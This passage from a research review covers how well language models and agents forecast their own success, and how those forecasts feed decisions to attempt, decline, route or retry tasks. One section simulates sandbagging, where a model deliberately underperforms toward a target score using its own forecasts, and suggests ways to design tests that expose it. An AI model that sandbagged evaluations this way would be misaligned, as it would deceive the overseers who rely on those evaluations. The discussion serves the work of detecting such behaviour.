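These models judged answers they had already given. The closest test of training models to forecast before an attempt is the one by Finlay and colleagues described earlier, in which a 30-billion-parameter model learned to forecast about 80% almost every time. The Brier reward may explain this result. Forecasting the exact chance of success on each task, instead of always forecasting the average, raises the average reward only by the variance of those chances. If half the tasks have a 90% chance and half have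 10%, the gain is 0.16. If the chances are 85% and 75%, it is only 0.0025, so the model benefits very little from telling the tasks apart. Training tasks should therefore vary widely in difficulty for the model.

### Results for agents

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of SAP trained agents with a Brier reward. He used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At each step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward compared each confidence estimate with the final result.

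Hathidara first trained on recordings of the untrained agent. The table gives pooled AUROCs on other recordings.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, controlling for step and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
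| Untrained model's certainty about its tokens | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Training clearly helped, but a formula that used only the step number and output length did better in two of the three simulations. The trained confidence still predicts success after controlling for both, so it contains some information that they don't. The WebShop figure is the least certain because it depends on only about 20 successful steps.

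The untrained model also looks worse than it was because it often failed to state its confidence in the required format, and Hathidara counted those cases as 50%. On the steps where it did give a number, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. Its token probabilities, which need no training, predicted success about as well as the trained model's confidence did, so they are worth trying before training if they are available.

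Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have scored 0.054 on the Brier score, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

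Ranking also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. At the first step alone, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The estimate at that step is almost an in-advance forecast, because the agent has chosen an action but hasn't yet seen its result. In a test without random sampling, the untrained agent's estimate at this point was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks.

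After training, the agent recognised earlier which tasks it would fail. It did not become detectably better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, though that comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks. Training also did not improve how well the agent's confidence ranked tasks after a few steps. Among the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, the success rate was 36% before training and 35% to 36% after.

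In TextWorld, live training improved the agent's ability to tell attempts that would succeed from those that would fail during the first three steps, but not over the whole attempt. Hathidara couldn't determine whether the reward for accuracy caused this or the agent had simply learned to state its confidence more consistently.

### Whether trained forecasts transfer

A model might learn how often it succeeds on its training tasks and predict the same rate on other tasks, as Finlay's model did with its 80%.

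Damani and colleagues' models transferred better, but their ECE on new kinds of question was still 0.21 to 0.25. The model trained on HotpotQA ranked new questions almost as well as familiar ones (an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.69), but its confidence was far from its actual success rate. Platt scaling could correct this, given a record of results on the new questions. The model trained on maths lost more of its ranking ability, which rescaling its confidence can't restore.

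The separate classifiers transferred less well. The one trained on maths had the higher AUROC on maths problems, but its AUROC fell almost to chance on other questions. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answers can draw on the same internal information it used to produce them, and that written reasoning about uncertainty also helps.

It is still unknown whether agents that learn to forecast their success in one setting can do so in another. Hathidara trained separate agents for each simulation, so the TextWorld result shows that the method works in a second setting, but not that an agent trained on household chores can forecast its success in a text adventure.

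### Whether trained forecasts go stale

A model's success rate can change after it has learned to forecast. This needn't be a problem during training, because the reward always uses the model's latest results. The HotpotQA model's success rate rose from 40% to 62%, and by the end its confidence closely matched the new rate. Damani and colleagues think that adjusting to this improvement may even have made the model's confidence more robust.

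Forecasts can become outdated once training stops rewarding their accuracy. If a developer keeps training the model for correctness alone, its confidence may stop matching its results, as happened in Finlay's experiments. Success rates can also change without any training. If better tools raise an agent's success rate from 20% to 40%, the agent will probably keep forecasting about 20% unless it can tell from its prompt how much the tools help.

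A user can detect this by continuing to compare forecasts with results. If the forecasts average 35% and are still accurate, the success rate on 100 new tasks should usually fall within about 9 points of 35%. If the agent solves 50 of them, its forecasts are probably now too low. Refitting the two numbers in the Platt formula would then take much less compute than training the agent again.

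## Deciding whether to attempt a task

Whether a task is worth attempting depends on the benefit of success and the loss from failure, as well as the chance of success, so even an accurate forecast isn't enough to decide.

### The threshold for an attempt

Suppose a task pays $G$ on success and costs $L$ on failure, while declining it earns nothing. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt earns on average

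$$pG - (1-p)L ,$$

which is positive under the same condition as in the earlier games where a model could answer or pass:

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L} .$$

If success pays one dollar and failure costs one dollar, the threshold is 0.5. If failure costs four dollars, the threshold rises to 0.8. The table shows what happens when a model forecasts a 0.85 chance of success on tasks it has a 0.5 chance of solving.

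| Gain, loss (dollars) | Threshold | Average profit the model expects | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | +0.70 | 0 |
| 1, 4 | 0.8 | +0.25 | −1.50 |

Suppose a model earns one dollar for completing a task and has a 50% chance of success, but forecasts a chance above 80%. It will attempt the task whether failure costs one dollar or four, because its forecast is above the break-even thresholds of 50% and 80%. If failure costs one dollar, the attempt breaks even on average. If failure costs four dollars, the attempt loses an average of 1.50 dollars. In general, a wrong decision costs $(G + L)$ times the distance between the true chance of success and the threshold, where $G$ is the gain from success and $L$ is the loss from failure.

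An attempt also uses tokens and time. If these cost $k$ whether or not the attempt succeeds, the threshold rises to $(L+k)/(G+L)$. For example, if success gains one dollar, failure loses one dollar, and computing costs 20 cents, the threshold is 0.6.

The threshold applies to the true chance of success, so an overconfident model's forecasts need correcting first. In the earlier example, Platt scaling corrected a forecast of 99% to 71%. If success pays one dollar and failure costs four, the threshold is 80%, so a user of that agent should turn down any task with a forecast of 99% or lower.

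### The contract experiment

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models make better decisions as they see their own results. They offered each model nine of the Python contracts described earlier, in sequence, and the model could gain or lose one dollar on each. The contracts came from the BigCodeBench problems that either all or none of the models in the original line-up had solved.

Nine contracts, each solvable or not, can form $2^9 = 512$ sequences. The researchers used every sequence once and filled it with randomly chosen problems. Half of the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, regardless of what came before, so a model couldn't profit by looking for a pattern. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced any problem that didn't fit the new model's results.

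For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code passed. Earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the prompt, along with the model's profit so far. If it declined, it got no result, so an overly cautious model had no direct evidence that it was declining contracts it could have completed.

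If a model accepts a share $a_S$ of the solvable contracts and a share $a_U$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

$$0.5\,a_S - 0.5\,a_U = 0.5\,(a_S - a_U) .$$

A model earns the maximum of 50 cents by accepting every solvable contract and no others. It earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract, declines every contract or decides by tossing a coin.

Over the nine contracts, GPT-4.1's forecasts stayed far too high, it kept accepting contracts at about the same rate, and its profit remained close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its contracts by the fifth, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract.

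### Why declining more contracts raised profits

Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve, and most other models' AUROC rose only slightly. The profits grew mainly because the models accepted fewer contracts. Declining at random wouldn't have helped, so they must have declined mostly the right ones, using information already in their forecasts.

Suppose a model predicts a 95% chance of success on 70% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and a 75% chance on all the others. If it accepts contracts with a forecast above 50%, it accepts all of them and earns nothing. If it accepts only those with a 95% forecast, it earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4), or 15 cents per contract. Its AUROC is 0.65 in both cases because its forecasts are the same.

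GPT-4.1's forecasts contained some unused information of this kind. In an earlier analysis of BigCodeBench forecasts, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) applied the threshold directly instead of letting the model decide. GPT-4.1 would have accepted every contract and earned nothing with a threshold of 0.5, but it would have earned about 10 cents per contract with the best threshold, 0.97. The researchers chose 0.97 using the same results, so a user who sets a threshold from past tasks might earn less.

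Selective acceptance also stops helping when too few or too many of the contracts are solvable. In the example above, accepting only contracts with a 95% forecast beats both accepting everything and declining everything when between 36% and 67% of the contracts are solvable. Below that range, the model should decline everything, and above it, the model should accept everything. Barkan and colleagues found that real forecasts also beat these two policies only in a fairly narrow middle range.

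The contract experiment is also easier than most real decisions, because a model could earn the full 50 cents just by identifying which problems are hard for all models.

### Recovering each model's attitude to risk

A risk-averse person prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. To measure risk aversion in the models, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contract decisions by the model's profit so far, $w$. For each value of $w$, they found the threshold $p_T$ that best separated the forecasts on accepted contracts from those on declined ones.

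They then assumed that a model whose forecast is exactly at the threshold values accepting and declining equally:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w) ,$$

where $u(w)$ is the utility, or subjective value, of having a profit of $w$ dollars. Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the utility of every other profit in turn. If the threshold is always 0.8, for example, $u(-1)$ is −4 and $u(2)$ is 1.25. The model acts as if losing its first dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good.

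All the models appeared risk-averse at every level of profit. This would explain why a small drop in forecasts could cause a large drop in acceptances. If a model accepts a task only when it forecasts at least an 85% chance of success, and its forecasts fall from 90% to 80%, it goes from accepting every task to declining every task. With a threshold of 50%, it would still accept them all.

But "risk aversion" may be the wrong explanation for the high thresholds. If it explained a constant threshold of 0.8, each extra dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to the model as the one before. Such a model, with no profit so far, would turn down a bet with a 70% chance of winning any sum, however large, and a 30% chance of losing one dollar. It seems more plausible that a model with a high threshold is allowing for its forecasts being too high. If it has learned that it succeeds on only half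 the tasks to which it gives an 85% chance, raising its threshold is sensible even without risk aversion.

Gambles with known odds avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to judge its own ability. On one such test, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek were less risk-averse. This fits poorly with the strong risk aversion inferred from Claude Sonnet 3.5's contracts, although the model versions may differ.

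A utility curve may also describe a model's choices badly, so *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) recommends first checking that it predicts them well. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory, a standard account of how people depart from expected utility, fit Gemma 2 9B's preferences among gambles.

### Whether the decisions are rational

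Barkan and colleagues call the contract decisions approximately rational because a fixed threshold at each level of profit predicted nearly all of them, and the resulting utility always rose with profit. In their view, the decisions were sensible given the models' forecasts, and the models lost money because those forecasts were too high.

The second reason adds little to the first. Rearranging the equation for $u$ gives

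$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\bigl(u(w) - u(w-1)\bigr) ,$$

so utility rises with profit for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. A model that declined everything below 95% would pass this test too, although the prompt told it to maximise profit.

If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold of zero already predicts 95% of its decisions, so the result means more for a model like Sonnet 3.5, which accepted about half. Some of the thresholds also depend on very little data. For example, a model can reach a profit of eight dollars before the last contract in only two of the 512 sequences.

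The prompt could also have produced part of the match. The model gave its forecast and its decision in one reply, so it could choose a percentage to suit the decision it was about to make. The prompt also told the model to decline any contract it wasn't confident about and to be "more judicious" after a failure. Sonnet 3.5 may have been following these instructions as much as learning from its results. To find out, researchers could repeat the experiment without them and ask for the forecasts in a separate conversation.

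Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and calculated its confidence from its token probabilities. They then asked the questions again with an extra option to decline. The earlier confidence was a much better predictor than question difficulty of which questions GPT-4o would decline, and the model was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. They also shifted Gemma 3 27B's activations towards high or low confidence, which moved the share of questions it declined between 7.0% and 66.5%. Confidence can therefore influence whether a model attempts a question.

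GPT-4o's confidence only loosely influenced which questions it declined. It declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence on other questions from the same set. If it had answered only the questions it was most confident about, its accuracy would probably have been above 90%.

These results also support the worry about asking for everything in one reply. When the prompt specified how confident GPT-4o had to be before answering, the instruction had already affected its confidence under that same prompt, and this confidence alone almost determined whether it answered. The confidence was measured from token probabilities, but the instruction could affect a stated percentage in the same way.

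### What happens when the stakes change

The contracts always had equal stakes, so they couldn't show whether a model adjusts its threshold. Wu, Tam and colleagues varied the stakes on multiple-choice questions in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025). The table gives the average points per question on GPQA when a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost eight and a refusal scored zero. With these stakes, the threshold for answering is an 8/9 (about 0.89) probability of being correct.

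| Model | Not told the stakes | Told the stakes | One prompt with separate steps | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.34 | −3.21 | −3.29 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.89 | −2.50 | −1.76 | −0.41 |
| Average of six models | −3.66 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |

Telling the models the stakes hardly helped. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that learned to decline half of its contracts lost many points here, where it had no feedback on earlier answers. Using separate prompts to answer, estimate confidence and decide helped a great deal, but the models would still have scored higher by refusing every question.

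The models could weigh the stakes correctly when they had no question to answer. Wu and colleagues gave them GPQA questions under rules where answering could lose a point but never gain one, and the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

Even with separate prompts, inaccurate confidence estimates led to bad decisions. GPT-4o scored lower when a wrong answer lost four points (−1.12) than when it lost eight (−0.05). This would happen if it put its confidence at around 85% on many questions it got wrong, since 85% is above the threshold for answering under the four-point penalty (80%) but below the threshold under the eight-point penalty (89%).

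In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models almost never declined to answer, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On that exam, when the penalty was ten points or more, only 12% to 62% of decisions, depending on the model, matched what the model's stated confidence implied. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

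A habit of attempting nearly everything could explain both this result and some of the contract decisions. Accepting every contract looks rational when stakes are equal and forecasts are above 50%, but the same habit looks reckless with a penalty of 100 points. The habit can't explain Sonnet 3.5's contracts. But since it may explain other models' decisions, a model that seems rational at equal stakes won't necessarily become more careful when mistakes are heavily penalized.

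A user can instead make the decision by applying the threshold to the model's stated confidence. When Wang and colleagues did this, the average score of all ten models on the hard questions rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash's own decisions had matched its confidence most often, yet it scored lowest under the rule, probably because its confidence was so often wrong.

### Costly and harmful actions

Barkan and colleagues infer that poor self-assessment currently limits what AI agents can do wherever failure has serious consequences. This hinders businesses that use agents for legitimate work, but also people who misuse agents and agents that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

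Overconfidence also limits sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance described earlier. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test but believes it can solve 80%. To score 40%, it would fail half the questions on purpose, and it would actually score 30%. When Barkan and colleagues simulated this strategy using real forecasts, every model scored well below its target. The models weren't trying to underperform, so the simulation shows only what would happen if they used those forecasts to do so. The shortfall also disappears if a model can solve every question, so a test meant to reveal sandbagging should include questions the model can't solve.

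Better forecasts would weaken both limits. Overconfidence may be easier to fix, since the Sonnet models made much better decisions after only a few contracts, even though they got little or no better at ranking them. Future models may also learn from published research that language models tend to be overconfident. Relying on overconfidence as a safeguard would therefore be risky. Weak discrimination may last longer, and it matters most for an agent that must not fail even once, because even with a very high threshold the agent will attempt some tasks that it will fail.

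## Routing tasks and allocating compute

When a forecast is low, declining the task isn't the only option. A user or an agent can also spend more on it, in one of four ways:

- send it to a stronger model
- let the model call a tool, such as a search engine
- ask a person
- give the same model more reasoning or more attempts.

Suppose the chance of success is $p$ without this help and $q$ with it, a solved task is worth $V$, and the help costs $k$. On average, the help pays for itself when

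$$(q - p)\,V > k .$$

Whether to get help with a task depends on how much the help would improve the chance of success, unlike the threshold for attempting the task. A stronger model is a good choice if it would raise the chance of success from a forecast of 50% to 90%, but a poor one if it would raise it only from 5% to 8%.

### Routers and cascades

A router chooses a model before any model has attempted the task, so it depends on a forecast of success. A cascade has a cheap model try first and passes the task to another model if the result looks wrong, so it depends on confidence estimated after the attempt or on a test of the result.

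*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that a router can pick any model from a large pool but can't change its choice after seeing the answer, whereas an ordinary cascade can reconsider but has to go through the models in a fixed order. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that a cascade also incurs the cost of every model it calls.

Some methods combine the two. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) describes a method by Dekoninck and colleagues that uses estimates of quality and cost to decide at each step which model to run next or whether to stop. They proved that this strategy is optimal for the given estimates, but inaccurate estimates can still lead to bad choices.

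### A worked example

Suppose a small model uses 1 unit of compute per task and solves 60 of 100 tasks, while a large model uses 10 units per task and solves 90% of any group of tasks. The small model estimates its chance of success on each task, and the user sends the tasks with low estimates to the large model.

If the small model flags 30 of the 40 tasks it would fail and 12 of the 60 it would solve, 42 tasks go to the large model. The small model solves 48 of the remaining 58, and the large model solves about 38 of its 42. Together they solve about 86 tasks and use 58 + 420 = 478 units. If the 42 tasks were chosen at random, the models would use the same number of units but solve only about 73 tasks in total.

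An overconfident small model might flag only 5 of the tasks it would fail, along with 1 it would solve. The two models then solve about 64 tasks for 154 units, because the small model still attempts nearly all the tasks it would fail.

The user can compensate for the overconfidence by moving the 42 tasks with the lowest forecasts, however high those forecasts are. If the small model still ranks its tasks well, the total returns to 86. But if it gives the same forecast to all 94 tasks it didn't flag, the user has to choose the other 36 tasks to move at random, and the total is about 74.

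| Policy | Tasks moved up | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Overconfident forecasts | 6 | 64 | 154 |
| Random choice | 42 | 73 | 478 |
| Lowest forecasts, mostly tied | 42 | 74 | 478 |
| Lowest forecasts, good ranking | 42 | 86 | 478 |
| Cascade, check as good as the forecast | 42 | 86 | 520 |
| Cascade, perfect check | 40 | 96 | 500 |
| Large model only | 100 | 90 | 1,000 |

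The good forecasts in this example are better than most agents' forecasts. Flagging 75% of the failures and 20% of the successes gives an AUROC of 0.78, while the best coding agents in Kaddour's study scored about 0.62 to 0.64. With an AUROC of 0.62, flagging 42 tasks would result in about 78 solved tasks.

The example also assumes that the large model does equally well on every group of tasks. In practice, tasks that a small model fails tend to be harder for a large one too. If the large model solved 98% of the tasks the small model solves and 78% of the tasks it fails, it would still solve 90% overall, but with good routing the two models would solve about 83 tasks instead of 86.

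The cascade uses 42 more units of compute than the router because the small model also attempts the tasks that are passed to the larger model. The router uses 378 units to solve 26 extra tasks, or about 15 units each, so at that rate 42 units would solve about three more. The cascade makes better use of compute if its check flags at least 33 failures and no more than 9 successes, which would make the check only slightly better than the forecast.

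### Confidence tokens

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024) introduces Self-REF, a method that trains small models to end each answer with one of two special tokens, meaning "confident" or "unconfident". The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. Because the token comes after the answer, the method is a cascade, although the title refers to routing.

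The table shows what share of questions Llama 3 8B had to pass to Llama 3 70B for the pair to do about as well as the 70B model alone.

| Source of confidence | Exam questions (MMLU) | Science (OpenBookQA) | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | Medical exams (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence tokens | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Answer's token probabilities, after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
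| Stated number | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |

The small model had an advantage because the researchers trained it on these kinds of questions but didn't train the 70B model. That training can't explain why the tokens beat the second method, which also used a fine-tuned model. But the tokens' advantage may not carry over to other tasks. After training on the science questions alone, Llama 3 8B had to pass on 70% of the exam questions instead of 39%.

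Chuang and colleagues also report that better calibration didn't guarantee better routing, which makes sense because routing a fixed share of questions depends only on how they are ranked by confidence. Their calibration figures are doubtful, though. On the word problems, the tokens have an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.40, but a forecaster with an ECE that low should have a Brier score of about 0.25 or less.

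### Models that route themselves

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to decide before answering whether to solve a question or delegate it. The researchers first sampled five attempts at each question to find out whether the model could solve it. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the model's choice matched the result and −1 if it didn't.

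The table gives the accuracy on maths problems when a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, answered the delegated ones.

| Who answered | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60% | 69% |
| Untrained model chose | 64% | 70% |
| Random choice | 65% | 72% |
| Trained model chose | 73% | 80% |
| Large model only | 86% | 86% |

The random choice delegated as many problems as the trained model did, and its accuracy suggests this was roughly a fifth of them. With so few calls to the large model, the trained 1.7B model achieved half of the possible gain, and the 4B model about two thirds.

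The untrained models did no better than random choice, but they may have delegated fewer problems, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair. On 722 Python problems, both untrained models attempted every problem and delegated none, even though a single attempt succeeded only 56% of the time for one model and 68% for the other. After training on maths or science, they delegated 8% to 17% of the Python problems, which is still too few for a user who gets one attempt. One reason may be that the training counted a maths problem as solvable if any of five attempts succeeded.

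Training a model to forecast can also damage its ability to solve problems. Yang and colleagues found that models trained to reproduce the correct choice kept on average only 34% of their original performance on maths, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it.

### Self-forecasts against outside predictors

The router can also be a separate program that predicts which tasks the small model will solve. Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, compared this approach with self-prediction. They added a special token to the end of the prompt and trained Qwen3-8B to forecast its success from its activations at that token. The added weights affect only this token, so the model's answers don't change. The separate predictor was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model trained to classify text. The table gives AUROCs for predicting Qwen3-8B's success.

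| Predictor | Exam questions and maths | HotpotQA | Chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.758 | 0.718 | 0.863 |
| Qwen's activations at the last prompt token | 0.871 | 0.810 | not reported |
| Qwen's activations at the special token | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.901 |

Using Qwen's activations produced most of the gain on the two sets of questions, and the special token added a smaller improvement. When questions with low forecasts went to Qwen3-32B, using the special token instead of an outside classifier reduced calls to the larger model by an average of 30% on exam questions and maths, and 41% on HotpotQA, at the same reliability. But the researchers counted every question sent to the larger model as solved, so these savings don't account for questions that both models fail.

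The results don't show that Qwen's predictions rely on information about itself that another model couldn't learn. A comparison with another model of Qwen's size would be fairer, because DeBERTa has 435 million parameters to Qwen's 8 billion, and classifiers of this kind often read only 512 tokens, while the HotpotQA prompts average about 1,500. In the earlier work on correctness models, a larger Qwen model predicted Llama's results better than Llama did.

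Yang and colleagues provide better evidence of self-knowledge. They had another model, OLMoE, attempt each Python problem 32 times, then built a router that delegated the problems OLMoE solved least often. The router delegated exactly as many problems as the trained Qwen models did, but the Qwen models' choices were more accurate by 0.05 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they had seen only the problem text. The Qwen models' choices still correlated with their own success rates when the researchers controlled for OLMoE's (0.22 to 0.32). They correlated much less with OLMoE's success rates when the researchers controlled for the Qwen models' own (0.04 to 0.09). A router based on a model more similar to Qwen might have been more accurate.

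Another model's record can predict an agent's success very well if the same tasks are hard for both. In the replays by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues described earlier, a policy that ordered software tasks by another model's results solved about 167 tasks, compared with 173 for a policy that knew the agent's own success rate on every task. The two models' success rates were correlated at 0.86.

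In a second data set, the record came from Llama 3 models and the agent was the stronger Qwen3-Coder. A method that started with this record solved 46 tasks, but it solved 53 when it started without a record and learned from the agent's own attempts. An outside predictor based on the wrong model can therefore be worse than none.

A new task has no such record, so an outside predictor has to use the task's description. The earlier static predictor, with an AUROC of 0.841, shows that this can work when the predictor pools data from many agents. Sometimes it is enough to choose one model for a whole kind of task. *Predicting Language Models’ Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports measures that indicate, without labelled data, whether a model suits a new prediction task. It also reports that a model's probabilities were a better guide to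 its individual errors on tasks it did well overall. Confidence may therefore be least useful for routing on the tasks a model does badly.

### Knowing when a tool is needed and acting on it

An agent also makes a routing decision when it chooses whether to answer from its own knowledge or call a tool. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks with a method called KAPRO. In one condition, the model lists the tools a task needs but can't use them. In the other, it works freely, and the researchers record which tools it calls.

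On 310 tasks that depend entirely on tools, the average overlap between the tools the models listed and the tools they needed was 97% to 99%. The tools they actually called often matched less well. Qwen3-235B scored 99% for the tools it listed but only 57% for the tools it called, while its reasoning version scored 98% and 97%.

A model can do well on such tasks by always saying that it needs the tools. On 398 tasks that need no tools, such as translation and summarising, the same Qwen3-235B model said that it needed no tools in only 8% of cases. The table shows other models' results on these tasks.

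| Model | Said it needed no tool | Called no tool | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 45% | 14% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 17% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 19% | 96% |

GPT-5 correctly predicted that it needed no tool on 39% of these tasks but called one anyway. Claude did the same on 42%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves a model's judgement but doesn't stop it from making unnecessary calls.

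However, the calls may have been useful. Nine of the 18 models avoided tools on fewer than a quarter of these tasks, and they passed 83% to 96% of the tasks. Of the seven that avoided tools on more than 40%, six passed 59% to 61%. The researchers used general criteria to decide which tasks need tools, and didn't check whether each model could solve them alone. A model that calls a calculator for a sum it often gets wrong is judging its own ability correctly, but KAPRO would count the call as a mistake. The language model that graded the tasks may also have favoured answers with tool calls, since it judged the agent's steps as well as the answer.

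Researchers could separate these explanations by running each model on the same tasks with and without tools. The difference in success rates would be $q - p$ in the formula above, and a good agent should use a tool when that difference is large enough to justify the call.

### More reasoning and more attempts

Suppose a model's attempts at a task are independent, each with a chance of success $\lambda$, and a test can recognise a correct result. After $b$ attempts, planning one more raises the chance of at least one success by

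$$\lambda(1-\lambda)^b .$$

If a model has a 90% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the first three attempts add 90, 9 and 0.9 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance is 20%, they add 20, 16 and 12.8 points. A small budget should therefore go mostly to easier tasks, with a growing share going to harder tasks as the budget increases.

In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used this formula to divide a compute budget among problems. They predicted $\lambda$ from the model's activations after it had read the question, so they needed no trial attempts. On maths and coding problems, their method used up to 50% less compute to reach the same success rate as giving every problem the same number of attempts. The maths results assume a perfect checker, which users normally don't have.

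A small error in a forecast can waste many attempts. If a problem is impossible but its forecast is 1%, the first attempt seems to add 1 percentage point to the chance of solving it, which is more than the third attempt adds at the 90% task. The fiftieth still seems to add 0.6 points. In Damani and colleagues' coding experiment, the model failed every attempt at half of the problems, and with large budgets their most precise method did worse than giving every problem the same number of attempts. Giving the same number of attempts to all problems with similar forecasts fixed this.

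A model can also decide how to work on a problem. In *Select-then-Solve* (2026), models chose between methods such as answering directly, reasoning step by step and using tools. On average, they got 48.4% right, compared with 47.6% when they always answered directly. Choosing a method seems to be a separate skill from carrying it out. GPT-5 benefited from choosing, but Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B did much worse than when answering directly. They often chose tools even for questions that only required knowledge.

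A system can also use a prediction of failure to stop an attempt early. In replays by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping agents that looked likely to fail didn't help. They also describe a system, FailFast–RestartSmart, that restarts unpromising attempts, which reduced token use by 15% to 20% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, which fits their finding that useful signs of failure tend to appear late.

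Whether stopping helps also depends on what else the agent could do with the tokens. In replays with Qwen3-Coder, even a perfect failure detector didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, but it began to help at 25 million. With a small budget and thousands of tasks available, choosing easier tasks is probably a better way to avoid failures than stopping partway.

### When a cheap attempt beats a forecast

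Compared with a cascade, a forecast can save only the compute used to check results and to run the small model on tasks that then go to the large model. In the worked example, a perfect forecast would send exactly the 40 tasks that the small model fails to the large model, using 460 units of compute in total. A cascade with a perfect check that used no compute would solve the same 96 tasks with 500 units, so the forecast would save only 8%. To save anything, the forecast itself would have to use less than 0.4 units per task, or 40% of the compute for a small-model attempt.

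A perfect forecast saves more over the cascade when the two models' prices are closer. If the large model cost 2 units instead of 10, a perfect forecast would cost 140 units and the cascade 180, a saving of 22%. If failures went to a person at 100 units each, the saving would be only 1%. Letting a cheap model try before asking a person therefore usually makes sense, as long as the person can check its work quickly.

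Some forecasts take little compute. IntroLM forecasts success while the small model reads the prompt, which the model has to do anyway if it keeps the task. Yang's models wrote an average of 151 or 305 tokens before each decision, which took about half a second or less. If a local solution took 1,000 tokens, the shorter forecast would use about 15% as many tokens as an attempt. Delegating a fifth of the questions would save 20% of the local tokens, leaving a net saving of only about 5%. At the other extreme, some agents' forecasts of their token use cost more than the tasks themselves, as noted earlier.

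An attempt also usually provides better information than a forecast. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on maths problems, comparing forecasts based only on the question with checks that use the model's answers. On the same scale from 0 to 1, untrained forecasts scored at most 0.57. A check based on the token probabilities of one answer scored 0.76, and a check of whether five answers agreed scored 0.78. The trained forecast scored 0.80, but the checks were untrained and might improve with training.

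When a cheap model can write a program in seconds and good tests can check it, attempting the task is almost always better than forecasting success. Forecasts are more useful when an attempt takes an hour, when a failed attempt could send a wrong email or damage records, or when nobody can easily tell whether the result is right. The coding agents in Kaddour's study were no better at judging finished patches than at forecasting success, so a cascade that relied on their reviews would spend compute on every attempt and gain little information from it.

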